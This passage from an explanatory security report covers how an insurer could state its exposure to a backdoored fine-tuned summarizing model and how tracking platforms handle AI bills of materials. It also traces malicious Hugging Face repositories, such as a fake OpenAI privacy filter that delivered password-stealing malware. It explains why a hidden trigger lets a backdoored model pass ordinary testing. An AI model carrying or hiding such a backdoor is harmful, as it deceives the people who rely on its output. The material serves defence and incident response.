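Each broker can check this for itself by computing the hash of the tokenizer on its own server and comparing it with the one in the statement. The brokers still depend on the insurer to have made a sound tokenizer. The base model's publisher can say which tokenizer file is genuine, but not which one the insurer's product uses.

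### A backdoored base model

The insurer's claims assistant is a much harder case. Suppose the engineers built version 3.1 by fine-tuning `acme/summarizer`, which means that they trained it further on their own examples and so changed its weights. A researcher then reports the backdoor that the insurer has numbered AI-2026-014. The brokers want to know whether they are safe, and the insurer starts to write a statement:

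```
Product:          Claims assistant 3.1
Component:        acme/summarizer, at the harmful commit
Vulnerability:    AI-2026-014
Status:           not_affected
Justification:    ?
```

None of the standard labels plainly fits:

- `component_not_present` is true in a narrow sense, because fine-tuning produced a new weights file with a new hash. But the new weights came from the old ones, and the backdoor may have survived.
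- `vulnerable_code_not_present` requires the insurer to show that the harmful part is gone. An engineer can check whether a program still contains a certain function, but can't find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers.
- `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` is false, because the assistant runs the model on every claim. It would fit only if the model were a spare that the assistant never loaded.
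- `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` requires that no attacker can get the trigger into the model's input. Claimants write much of the text that the assistant reads, so an attacker could simply submit a claim.
- `inline_mitigations_already_exist` requires a protection that blocks the attack completely. If the backdoor only added web links to summaries, a filter that removed every link might qualify. But if it made the model leave out signs of fraud, the summary would look normal and a filter would have nothing to catch.

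The insurer could leave out the label and write an impact statement instead, such as "We tested the model and saw no harmful behaviour." This statement would meet the formal requirements, but its value would depend on whether the testers knew the trigger.

If they did, they could try the trigger on the original model to confirm that the test works, and then try it and close variations on the fine-tuned model. A clean result would be useful evidence about that trigger, although the model could have a second one.

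Testers who don't know the trigger can learn very little from a clean result. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens, the units of text that a model processes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible sequences. Ten thousand test prompts of about a thousand tokens each contain at most 10 million of these, or about one in 12 million, so the backdoored model would almost certainly pass.

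The insurer should therefore set the status to `under_investigation` at first. The standard has no status for "probably not affected", so if the insurer still can't rule out the backdoor after testing, it should change the status to `affected` and recommend that brokers stop using version 3.1. This may alarm some brokers unnecessarily, since the fine-tuning could have removed the backdoor.

The insurer could then train version 3.2 from a different base model. `component_not_present` would be a sound claim for that version, supported by the training logs and the recorded source of the weights.

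Several parties could contribute evidence about version 3.1. The researcher may know the trigger, an outside laboratory could run the tests, and the insurer knows how it fine-tuned the model. The original publisher could say which commits are harmful, but if it planted the backdoor itself, nobody should rely on its answer. Even their combined evidence couldn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

### Writing statements automatically

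A large inventory can match thousands of vulnerabilities, too many for people to judge one by one. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, describe software that observes an AI application while it runs and then writes VEX statements in CSAF format. They designed it for applications in which a model can call outside tools. It gives the status "affected" only if all three of these conditions hold:

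1. The application contains the vulnerable component.
2. The application uses that component during the run.
3. The network and permission rules would allow the attack.

In one example, an application contains a vulnerable library for web requests, but a network rule blocks all outgoing connections. The software that generates the exploitability statement therefore lists the application as not affected. This is reasonable for the server it observed, but a supplier couldn't safely send the same statement to every customer. CISA's label for built-in protections applies only if users can't turn them off, and a customer may be able to change its own network rules.

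The researchers tested the software on about 10,000 component entries in simulated workloads of 50 to 5,000 components. They took about 62% of the entries from real container images and public SBOMs and generated the rest. For vulnerabilities marked "affected", they report a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 score of 0.93. Those precision and recall figures would give an F1 score of 0.94, but averaging over several rounds of testing could explain the difference. An ordinary inventory search had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.88. The new method produced up to 42% fewer false positives.

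These scores are less impressive than they look because they measure agreement with the researchers' own rules, not success in predicting attacks. The researchers had no consistent outside record of which vulnerabilities an attacker could really exploit, so they set the correct answers using rules that require evidence from the running application. They then trained and scored the classifiers against those answers. The ordinary search was also at a disadvantage because it had no information about the running application. Twelve specialists reviewed 250 of the statements and largely agreed with one another, which makes the classifications more plausible but doesn't replace a test against real attacks.

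Adding models, prompts and tools to the software list improved precision by about 9 percentage points, and observing the running application added another 12 to 15. The researchers also report that the fuller records and runtime evidence changed the result in 31% of AI-specific cases, though they describe this as a share of artifacts in one passage and of vulnerability cases in another. The vulnerabilities in those cases were in serving software, connectors and other libraries, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a backdoored model.

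The software would probably assess a model poorly. When Radanliev and colleagues deleted 10–30% of the runtime records at random, their rules tended to give "not affected" where evidence was missing. They call this conservative, but for a security team it is the more dangerous mistake, because a gap in monitoring could hide a real problem. A backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the run would also leave no evidence. They acknowledge that the software can miss attack paths that nothing triggered, and they exclude poisoned training unless it results in something that runs on the deployed system. They present their results as evidence that the method is feasible under controlled conditions, not as a measure of its accuracy in real use.

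*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) tests a related system in secure research environments. Three rule-based programs record the software before a job starts, observe the job, and decide the status of each vulnerability. Two of the four statuses, "Affected: Mitigated" and "Affected: Requires Review", aren't in CISA's list, so other tools would have to translate them. Under CISA's rules, a vulnerability that an existing protection fully blocks would normally be `not_affected`, but a tool that read only the first word of "Affected: Mitigated" would raise an alarm.

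The system gave the same VEX results every time the researchers repeated a job, a reported 100% match, but repeatable results can still be wrong. The jobs they describe in detail are ordinary data analysis, such as anonymizing records and fitting a logistic regression, and none of them uses a language model. The system also can't yet take in the advisories that suppliers publish in CSAF format, so an insurer using it would still need another way to receive a warning about a model.

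### Who issues statements about models

Docker publishes VEX statements for container images, and Go developers can generate them for their programs. It is unclear whether any model publisher issues them for its models. The formats don't rule it out, because OpenVEX accepts as a product anything that a bill of materials can describe, including a model.

Model publishers face little pressure to start issuing VEX statements. According to CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023), most suppliers decide on business grounds whether to issue one, while open-source developers who work on their own may make a more personal choice. Someone who shares a model for free under a nickname may never have heard of VEX.

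A publisher could still make a very useful statement about what its model was not built from. If news of the backdoor in `acme/summarizer` spread, publishers of other summarizing models could state that they had not built theirs from it, and give `component_not_present` as the reason. CISA says that suppliers may use this label in advance to reassure customers about a widely publicized vulnerability. Often only the publisher knows what a model was built from, so without these statements the insurer would have to ask each publisher separately.

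## Which tracking platforms accept AI bills of materials, and what do they do with them?

A tracking platform collects an organization's bills of materials, checks the listed components against published warnings, and alerts staff when it finds a match. Several platforms accept files that list models, but a platform can accept such a file and still ignore the models.

### Four meanings of "support"

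A vendor that advertises support for AI BOMs may mean any of these abilities:

- Accepting: the platform reads the file without an error.
- Keeping: it stores the details specific to AI, such as the model card, the training datasets and the models that this one came from.
- Matching: it compares each model with a source of warnings.
- Alerting: it notifies whoever is responsible for the affected deployment.

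A platform can accept a file and still ignore most of its contents. Mend's platform for tracking software components processes only components of type `library`, according to *SBOM Schema Import*, a page in Mend's documentation. The record for the insurer's support assistant, described earlier, has nine entries, and only the serving library has that type. Mend's platform would ignore the other eight, including the weights, the tokenizer, the adapter and the dataset.

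CycloneDX allows one component to be nested inside another, but Sonatype's Lifecycle product leaves nested components out of its analysis while still treating the file as valid, according to Sonatype's *CycloneDX Application Analysis*. The insurer's engineers might well nest the weights, tokenizer, chat template and loader script inside the entry for the base model's repository, and Lifecycle would then analyze none of the four.

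### What Dependency-Track accepts and keeps

OWASP Dependency-Track is a free, open-source platform built around CycloneDX. More than 20,000 organizations use it, according to the project. Its developers rebuilt it for version 5.0, which came out in June 2026, and have since released 5.1.

Suppose the insurer wants to upload the support assistant's record as a CycloneDX 1.7 file. Dependency-Track accepts that format from version 5.1, and it added support for CycloneDX 1.6 in June 2024 (Dependency-Track, 2024). The platform's own descriptions mention only CycloneDX, so the insurer would probably have to convert an SPDX file first.

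The platform then checks the file against the CycloneDX schema, the formal description of what a valid file may contain. Dependency-Track (2024) introduced this check in May of that year. The check should reject the record template by Radanliev and colleagues because it gives models the invalid type `ai-model`. According to the Dependency-Track (2026) release notes, administrators can exempt projects from the check, and the platform can send a notification when a file fails it.

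It is less clear what the platform keeps. According to Dependency-Track, version 5 tracks libraries, frameworks, applications, containers, operating systems, firmware, hardware and services. The version 4 documentation also lists files. Neither list includes models or datasets, and the release notes for versions 4.12.1 to 4.14.3 don't mention them. In the 5.0 announcement, Dependency-Track calls the platform "the natural place to inventory" AI models, among other things, but doesn't describe any feature for them. Niklas Düster, who co-leads the project, told the interviewer Viktor Petersson that users can upload "any kinds of bills of materials", but this only concerns which files the platform accepts.

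The missing detail matters because several of the searches described earlier depend on fields that ordinary software doesn't have. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* lists `modelCard`, `modelParameters` and `ancestors` among the fields for recording a model. If Dependency-Track dropped the adapter's model card, a search for the "open-helpdesk" dataset would no longer find the assistant. Labels stored as component properties, such as the one marking a component as a tokenizer, are more likely to be kept, because the platform has supported properties since May 2024.

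The insurer can test this by uploading the record, exporting it as CycloneDX 1.7 and comparing the two files. If the export includes the model card, the platform kept it. If the card is missing, the insurer should also check the platform itself, because the database may still hold data that the export left out. According to the project's issue tracker, exports stayed at CycloneDX 1.5 for a time after the developers added support for uploading version 1.6.

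### How Dependency-Track looks for matches

Dependency-Track's *Vulnerability analysis* explains what happens after an upload in version 5:

1. The platform writes a new, temporary CycloneDX file containing the project's components and the identifiers that its analyzers need. (An analyzer is a module that looks up known vulnerabilities.)
2. Each active analyzer looks up the components it can handle and ignores the others.
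3. The platform merges the results and records each match as a finding.
4. It applies the organization's vulnerability policies, which can suppress a finding automatically, and sends notifications.
5. It checks the project against the organization's other policies.

At step 2, the platform's internal analyzer skips most of the insurer's record. The analyzer uses local copies of three public sources: the National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's advisories and OSV. According to Dependency-Track's *About vulnerability data sources*, the analyzer doesn't evaluate a component that has neither a purl nor a CPE name. Of the nine entries, only the base model's repository and the serving library have a purl. The weights, tokenizer, chat template and loader script have file names and hashes, but the analyzer doesn't match advisories by hash. The adapter and the dataset have only the insurer's internal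 IDs.

The serving library should match well, because the public sources widely use its type of purl. The base model's purl starts with `pkg:huggingface`, and the analyzer will match it only to an advisory whose purl has exactly the same type, author and name. Few if any published advisories identify a model that way. If OSV began to publish such advisories, the insurer might also have to change its settings to receive them, since an administrator can choose which parts of OSV to copy.

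The outside services that the platform can query don't obviously help with AI models. Dependency-Track's *Vulnerability Analyzers* lists 14 purl types for Sonatype's OSS Index and 12 for Snyk, but neither list includes `huggingface`. VulnDB, a commercial database, matches by CPE name, which most models don't have.

The insurer might not notice any of this. If an analyzer fails, the platform sends an error notification and keeps the analyzer's earlier findings, because a missing result doesn't prove that a component is safe. The documentation doesn't mention a notification for components that every analyzer ignores. If a project contains nothing the analyzers can use, the analysis ends early. The support assistant's page could therefore show no findings for the base model even if someone had published a warning about it.

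Version 5 introduced a check that compares a component's hash with the one the upstream package registry published and flags any difference, without needing an advisory. This would be very useful for detecting a tampered tokenizer, but only if the platform could fetch the genuine file's hash from Hugging Face. The version 4 documentation lists eight registries with built-in support, including PyPI and npm, but not Hugging Face. It is unclear whether version 5 has added it.

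### Who receives the alert

Alerting is the platform's strongest feature. It can send notifications by email, Slack, Microsoft Teams and other channels, and since October 2024 administrators have been able to limit an alert to projects with a particular tag. It also distinguishes newly reported vulnerabilities in components the insurer already uses from known vulnerabilities in components it has just added.

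These alerts identify the affected project but not the machine. The insurer could set up a separate project for each environment in which the support assistant runs, or tag the project with the team that operates it. An alert would then reach the right people, but the platform would contain only the information about the forty branch offices that somebody had entered.

Two settings could cause trouble in an incident. A vulnerability policy can suppress a finding before the platform sends any notification, so a rule meant to suppress false alarms could also hide a real vulnerability. Version 5 can also delete inactive versions of a project after a set period, including versions a team would need to see what was running on an earlier date.

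### Private entries as a substitute for a feed

Dependency-Track also lets an organization define its own vulnerabilities, and treats the resulting findings in the same way as findings from public sources. The insurer could use this for `acme/summarizer`, the backdoored model that it numbered AI-2026-014:

1. An analyst creates a private vulnerability called AI-2026-014.
2. The analyst adds `pkg:huggingface/acme/summarizer` as an affected component, with each harmful commit as an affected version.
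3. The platform compares the entry with the stored record of every project, including records that the insurer uploaded months earlier.
4. Each match becomes a finding and triggers an alert to the project's owner.

The insurer doesn't need to upload anything again for step 3. Version 5.0 analyses every project once a day, while version 5.1 checks projects continuously and analyses each one again when its last analysis becomes too old. In an emergency, staff can also start an analysis by hand, which runs before the scheduled ones.

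The analyst should list each harmful commit individually, not as a range. The documentation has no example of a private entry for a model, so the insurer should rehearse with an invented model before it needs the method. This would test matching and alerting together.

The adapter and the dataset can't match such an entry until they have purls. The engineers could give them `generic` purls, such as `pkg:generic/insurer/support-tone@1`, and an analyst could then create private entries for them. But Snyk's analyzer accepts `generic` purls, so if the insurer uses that analyzer, the platform might send the adapter's name to Snyk. Marking the adapter as internal prevents this, because analyzers must not send an internal component's data to outside services.

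A file with no purl needs a different method. For the tampered tokenizer, the insurer could write a policy that reports a violation whenever a component's SHA-256 hash matches the published one, and that could also fail the build of any new application containing the file. This works only if the file has its own entry and the platform stores its hash. The 5.0 announcement says that component policies use an expression language called CEL but doesn't list the fields they can read, so the insurer would need to confirm that hashes are among them. The insurer should also apply the policy to all versions of a project. Since platform version 4.12, administrators have been able to limit a policy to a project's latest version, which would miss an older one still running in a branch office.

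With both methods, someone at the insurer has to hear about the malicious model, work out its identifiers and type them in, and every other organization has to do the same. That is manageable for a few serious cases each year, but it can't replace a feed that adds hundreds of entries automatically.

Private entries may also end up at the bottom of the list. Version 5.1 uses catalogs from CISA and its EU counterpart, ENISA, to mark findings that attackers are known to have exploited, and it identifies them by CVE number or a linked identifier. AI-2026-014 has neither, so the team will miss the backdoored model if it looks only at marked findings.

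Version 5.1, however, makes it easier to tell business partners about a private entry, because the VEX statements the platform exports now name the affected component. Earlier exports named only the project, so they couldn't show when one vulnerability affected several components in different ways.

### GUAC

GUAC is an open-source project that combines bills of materials and other security documents into a graph, so that users can look up how components are connected. Red Hat's Trusted Profile Analyzer is based on Trustify, a program in GUAC's code repositories. According to a Red Hat development ticket, the analyzer reads AI BOMs in CycloneDX 1.6, looks for components of type `machine-learning-model`, and labels them as AI models on screen.

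This is better evidence of a platform recognizing a model as a model than Dependency-Track offers. But the ticket doesn't show whether Trustify keeps the model card or the links to datasets, or that it matches models to CVEs. The ticket is for a different product, Red Hat Advanced Cluster Security, and explicitly excludes matching AI models to CVEs from that phase of the work.

### Syft, Grype and Trivy

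Open-source scanners often produce the records that tracking platforms read. One of them, Anchore's Syft, lists the software in a container image or folder. In September 2025, Anchore (2025) published a plan for Syft to recognize models in GGUF, a file format common for quantized models, and record them in CycloneDX 1.6 as machine-learning models with basic properties.

Under the plan, Syft would read only each file's header, which describes the model, and skip the weights. This is much faster for files of many gigabytes. But a record made this way would lack the file's content hash, so the insurer would have to compute that separately.

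Grype, Anchore's companion tool to Syft, checks component lists against known vulnerabilities. Trivy, the scanner involved in the LiteLLM theft, both produces and checks these lists. Dependency-Track's settings for Trivy have options for language libraries and operating system packages, but none for models. It isn't established whether either scanner can match a model to an advisory when used alone.

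### Commercial products

JFrog sells a platform for storing and checking software packages that, by its own account, goes further than the open tools in recording models. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a record for each model in its catalog, covering the model's origin, license, architecture, training context and risk assessment. The product fills in what it can from the model's source or from the logs of JFrog's own training jobs. Users can complete some fields by hand, and *View, Edit, and Export ML-BOM* shows how to export the result in CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0. The two guides describe records that JFrog creates, so they don't establish whether a customer can import a supplier's AI BOM.

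Xray, JFrog's scanner, has its own identifiers for components. JFrog's *XRAY* gives `huggingface.ml://` as the prefix for models from Hugging Face. This isn't a purl prefix, so the insurer would have to translate the identifier in a public warning before searching for it. Xray also has a generic prefix for files that don't come from a package manager. It can contain a SHA-256 hash, which could make it easier to search manually for a tampered tokenizer.

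Snyk claims that its product Evo finds the models in a company's code and endpoints and writes them to a CycloneDX AI BOM with model cards. Snyk says Evo supports eight outcomes that customers want, such as tracking licenses, classifying models by task and governing where people use them. Matching models to security advisories isn't one of them.

When a commercial product flags a model, the team needs to know whether the product scanned the file or matched an advisory. A scanner can open a pickle file, find a command that contacts an unfamiliar server, and report the file as malicious. It needs no identifier or advisory, and might catch the file on the day somebody uploads it. But each vendor sets its own rules, so another scanner may disagree, and scanning for hostile code doesn't help with a backdoor that involves none. A product can match an advisory only after somebody has investigated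 the model and published its identifiers. Any organization with that advisory and a good record of its models can then find the model, even if no scanner detects a problem.

The risk assessment in JFrog's record could rest on either kind of evidence, or on an answer an employee typed in. The insurer should ask which it was before treating a favourable assessment as proof that nobody has warned about the model.

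### The platforms compared

In the table, "not established" means the documentation discussed above isn't enough to answer the question. The entries for JFrog and Snyk are based on the vendors' own claims.

| Platform | Accepts an AI BOM | Keeps model details | Matches models to warnings | Alerts the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-Track 5.1 | Yes, CycloneDX up to 1.7 | Not established | Private entries by purl; no public source of model warnings established | Yes, by project |
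| Trustify (GUAC) | Yes, CycloneDX 1.6 | Model type only; the rest not established | Not established | Not established |
| Syft | Not established; planned to write them for GGUF files | Basic properties planned | Not established | Not established |
| Grype | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Trivy | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
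| JFrog AI Catalog and Xray | Not established; exports them | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| Snyk Evo | Not established; writes them | Yes, in the files it writes | Not established | Not established |
| Mend | Yes, CycloneDX | No, keeps libraries only | No, for imported models | No, for imported models |
| Sonatype Lifecycle | Yes, CycloneDX | Ignores nested entries; the rest not established | Not established | Not established |

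## What can be traced after a malicious model is removed from Hugging Face?

A tracking platform can match a malicious model only after someone has entered its identifiers, and by then Hugging Face has often taken the model down. Removal stops new downloads from that address but doesn't delete the copies people already have. A company has to rely mostly on its own records to find its copies, because Hugging Face doesn't appear to warn past downloaders or publish a list of what it removes.

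### A false copy of an OpenAI model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter (`openai/privacy-filter` on Hugging Face), a model that finds and blanks out personal details in text. Early in May an imitation appeared on Hugging Face as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The fullest account is *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by HiddenLayer, the AI security company that discovered the imitation.

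The attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's PDF. They changed the instructions to have users copy the whole repository to their computer and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux or a Mac. The script showed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader while it fetched a command from a public website and ran it in the background. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys for other servers. On Linux and Macs, the command failed without an error message.

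The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that look automatically generated and follow one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits.

HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May, reported it to Hugging Face and published a warning that afternoon, while the repository was still online. HiddenLayer first told people who had run the files on Windows to change their passwords and scan the machine. It later updated the warning to tell them to erase and reinstall the machine, and not to log in to anything from it beforehand, so a team that followed only the first version would have done too little.

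Hugging Face removed the repository and confirmed that it had broken the site's terms of service. HiddenLayer had meanwhile found six more malicious repositories under the account `anthfu`, all uploaded on 24 April, with names that suggested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models. They contained a slightly different loader script that fetched its commands from the same address. Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the linked repositories are gone too.

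### What there was to search for

HiddenLayer's warning lists seven repository names and six SHA-256 hashes. Three of the hashes are for files in the repositories (two versions of `loader.py` and one `start.bat`), and the other three are for programs that the attackers kept on outside servers. The warning includes no commit hashes and no hash for any weights file.

The theft didn't depend on the weights. If the insurer from the earlier examples had recorded a hash for the weights but not for the loader script, it could have found the repository only by name.

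The script's hash is also weaker evidence than a file hash usually is, because the script fetched its commands from outside and the attackers could change what it did without changing the file. HiddenLayer saw one of the downloaded files change over time, and on 26 April the attackers' server was delivering a different malicious program. Two machines with identical copies of `loader.py` could therefore have received different malware, so finding the script doesn't establish what it did on a particular day.

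The people most at risk were those who ran the files by hand. Suppose an analyst at the insurer wants to remove customers' names from old claims. She has read about OpenAI's new model, opens the wrong repository and runs `start.bat` on her Windows laptop. No bill of materials would show this, even if the insurer had a complete inventory of its production systems. The same was true of the LiteLLM download through a code editor.

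### Downloads and victims

The download count doesn't support the claim in Fadilpašić's report that the malware reached "more than 240,000 computers". Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, usually `config.json`, including requests that check a file without downloading it. A program that requests the same file a thousand times can add a thousand downloads. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also says the attackers probably made some of the downloads themselves to push the repository up the rankings.

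The count can also be too low. According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the site may not count people who clone a repository (copy all of it with Git). The attackers instructed users to clone the repository, so some of the real victims may not be among the 244,000.

In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a forum thread from July 2026, users report that all-time download counts fell from one day to the next, and suggest treating the drops as corrections. An honest publisher whose account was hijacked would not have a list of who downloaded the model either. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers download totals for each repository.

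The same confusion arose in November 2026, when a project called malspark found five malicious models that had 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) links to malspark's report, whose title describes the downloads as "2400+ Victims". The models were in the GGUF format, and Hugging Face counts every GGUF file separately, so one person who cloned a repository with four such files would have added four downloads without running any of the files.

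### What the removal deletes and what it leaves

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Hugging Face Content Policy* that the policy lists malicious code among the content "subject to immediate action" and that the company can remove or disable content and suspend accounts.

A disabled repository has not necessarily been deleted. In the code of Hugging Face's download library, *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*, a repository's record has a `disabled` field alongside its commit hash and list of files. HiddenLayer describes the privacy-filter repository as both disabled and deleted, and The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled access to it. Hugging Face may still have the files, which could help the police or its own staff, but a company that wants to know whether it downloaded them can't count on seeing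 them.

| Item | After the removal |
|---|---|
| Repository page and model card | Closed to the public; parts survive in news reports and security warnings |
| Files and commit history | Closed to the public; Hugging Face may keep a copy |
| File hashes | Available only if somebody recorded or published them |
| Discussion threads | May stay readable |
| Clones and caches on users' machines | Unchanged |
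| A company's internal mirror | Unchanged, and may go on supplying the files |
| Re-uploads and copies on other sites | Unchanged until somebody reports each one |

A thread called *Malware* shows how little may remain after a removal. A user reported that a repository was supplying commands to password-stealing malware, and a reply announced that Hugging Face had disabled the repository. Months later, another user who couldn't see the files objected. The two then had to establish whether the repository had contained a model at all, and the first user described its contents from memory. Anyone tracing a download after a removal faces the same difficulty, and usually can't ask someone who saw the files.

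Copies of a malicious model can stay online after the original is removed. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that after Hugging Face disabled the malspark models, one copy was still live on Ollama, another site for sharing models. People sometimes deliberately re-upload banned models elsewhere. When Civitai, a site for image models, announced that it would ban models of real people, its users organized a campaign to save them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Few people would knowingly do this with a password stealer, but someone who had copied the fake privacy filter because it seemed useful could have uploaded it again without knowing what it did. Altered versions are even harder to recognize.

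### Whom Hugging Face tells

There is no sign that Hugging Face contacted users who had downloaded the fake privacy filter. HiddenLayer wrote that it was publishing its warning for those users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains how to report a repository, which opens a public discussion, but it doesn't mention notifying past downloaders or listing removals.

Hugging Face can contact its users when it knows who they are. In 2024 it suspected that somebody had gained access to secrets stored in Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. It cancelled the exposed access tokens and emailed the affected members, according to Dataconomy's *Huggingface was hacked* (2024). But people can download a public model without an account, and Hugging Face may then have little more than their IP address. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* mentions using IP addresses to group dataset downloads,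 so its servers do receive them, but the company can't email an IP address, and a whole office may share one.

Emails to the logged-in users would still be useful, but they would reach only some of the people affected, and a company would need to make sure that staff passed them on to the security team.

Hugging Face may also remove a model without explaining why. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in early October the site took down a model that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Similar models stayed up, some from the same account, and the company didn't answer questions about why it had removed that one. So if the insurer's server suddenly can't find a model, that is poor evidence of malware. The owner may have deleted it, or Hugging Face may have removed it for a reason unrelated to security.

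It isn't clear whether Hugging Face permanently blocks the name of a repository it has removed for malware. Strangers have been able to register the names of deleted accounts, so a team should record the dates along with the name and treat anything that later appears under that name as a new model.

Blocking an account name wouldn't stop a determined attacker. In November 2026 JFrog found an account that had published a fake Llama model, and five hours later the account returned under a different name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), and JFrog found no real victims.

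### Two earlier finds

JFrog found the roughly one hundred malicious models that researchers disclosed in February 2024. According to an Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024) in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, Hugging Face had not detected any of them, but most seemed to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users. A company that found one on its servers therefore had reason to investigate, but not yet to assume a theft.

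A year later ReversingLabs found models with malicious code hidden in their pickle files in a new way. The code opened a reverse shell on the victim's machine, as heise online's *Hugging Face* reports. Because the code was in the model file itself, an inventory with a hash for every weights file could have found an exact copy even after the removal, provided that ReversingLabs or someone else published the hash. A match would identify the code that opened the connection, but not what an attacker did through it.

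The fake privacy filter's harmful code was in a separate script, and one of the models JFrog found in November had no weights at all. A team that recorded only weights would have been reasonably prepared for the 2025 case but badly prepared for these two.

In the malspark case, what a team has depends on when it downloaded the model. An account called Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with a malicious program attached to the end of the weights file, in a part that software for running models doesn't read. On 26 November the account changed the chat template, after which the model tried to start the program. According to ThreatRoundup, earlier downloads contain the program but not the trigger. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so the change also gave the file a new hash. A warning with only the final hash would miss the earlier copies, and a team that knows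 only the model's name can't tell which version it has.

The Next Web (2026) concludes from the JFrog and ReversingLabs finds that the problem "has scaled", but more finds may partly reflect more searching. According to Faisal, malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, although a scan can find only the kinds of malware it looks for.

### How to trace a removed model

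Suppose the insurer's security team reads HiddenLayer's warning on 8 May, after the removal. It could work in this order:

1. Save a dated copy of the warning, and list every repository name, file hash and network address in it.
2. Search the inventory for the names and the hashes, including the records of versions no longer in use.
3. Search the logs and stored files of any internal proxy or mirror.
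4. Search the caches and disks of servers, laptops and build machines.
5. Search code, notebooks, saved commands and build logs for the repository names.
6. For each copy, find out whether anybody ran it.

At step 1 the team should search from 24 April, when the six `anthfu` repositories appeared, not from May. Its tools should ignore case when comparing hashes, because one of the six in HiddenLayer's list begins with a capital C. The team should also reread the warning after a day or two.

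A proxy can be the most useful source in step 3. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to connect Hugging Face's download library to Artifactory, JFrog's store for software packages, by changing an address on each machine. Model requests then go through the company's own server, where the team can search the logs and stored copies. If the proxy has a copy of the malicious repository, the team should block it at once, because the proxy may still supply it after Hugging Face has removed it. The team should move the copy somewhere safe instead of deleting it, since it may now be the only one they can examine.

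The proxy also needs its own entry in the inventory. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by late July JFrog had fixed a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

The proxy setting affects only programs that use the download library. The analyst who followed the attackers' instructions and cloned the repository with Git would have connected directly to Hugging Face, unless the insurer's firewall blocked direct connections. An empty proxy log therefore doesn't rule out that the model was downloaded to her laptop.

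Cloning also complicates step 4. The download library keeps its files in a standard cache folder, but a clone can be anywhere on the disk, so a team that searches only the cache will again miss the analyst.

Hugging Face's *Downloading files* explains that the library labels a cached file with its SHA-256 hash only if the repository stores the file with Git LFS, an add-on for large files. It labels other files, normally including small scripts like `loader.py`, with a different type of hash that Git uses. If the team compares these labels with HiddenLayer's SHA-256 hashes, it will find no match even when the malicious script is in the cache. It has to compute the SHA-256 hash from each file's contents.

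### Downloaded or executed?

A copy on a disk shows that somebody downloaded the repository. The response should be much stronger if somebody also ran it on Windows. Suppose the search turns up these four machines:

| Machine | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's Windows laptop | A clone, and a log showing that `start.bat` ran | Compromised; erase it and replace every password and key it held |
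| Data scientist's Mac | A clone, and a saved command that ran `loader.py` | The script ran, but its Windows command should have failed; delete the clone and check the logs |
| Linux test server | A copy in the cache, and no sign that anybody ran it | Downloaded only; keep the evidence and remove the copy |
| Manager's Windows desktop | No copy, but a connection to the attackers' server on 6 May | Treat as compromised, since somebody may have deleted the files |

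The manager's desktop is the easiest to overlook, because neither an inventory nor a search for files would find it. HiddenLayer recommends searching old network logs for connections to the listed addresses. The insurer should do this for every machine, including those without a copy.

A connection to the server that the attackers used to distribute their malware is much stronger evidence of an attack than a connection to the public site from which the script fetched its commands. Anyone can post text on that site, so a connection to it could be innocent unless the log contains the full address of the attackers' page. Many logs contain only the site's name.

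A clean scan in June would be weak evidence that a machine was never infected, because the malware removed some of its own traces and HiddenLayer found that it set up nothing to survive a restart. It could copy the passwords in a single run, so logs from the time are better evidence than the machine's current state.

### What must already exist on the day of the removal

Most of these steps fail if the insurer starts keeping records only after it hears the news. Beforehand it needs to have saved:

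- the name, commit and file hashes of every model that anyone downloads, deployed or not, with the date and the person or machine;
- a copy of the files themselves, at least for models in use;
- logs of which programs ran on each machine;
- network logs that go back further than the usual delay between an upload and its discovery;
- the old versions of its bills of materials.

In this case the logs needed to go back about two weeks, to 24 April. Another malicious model could stay online much longer before anyone notices, so deleting logs after a month is risky.

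The insurer can't get this history from Hugging Face afterwards. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a dashboard that shows an organization's administrators how much data each member has downloaded and the date of the latest download. The dashboard doesn't record which repositories, revisions or files members downloaded, and Hugging Face keeps the figures for 90 days. A script of a few kilobytes wouldn't stand out in those figures. If the analyst used a private account, or none, her download wouldn't appear at all.

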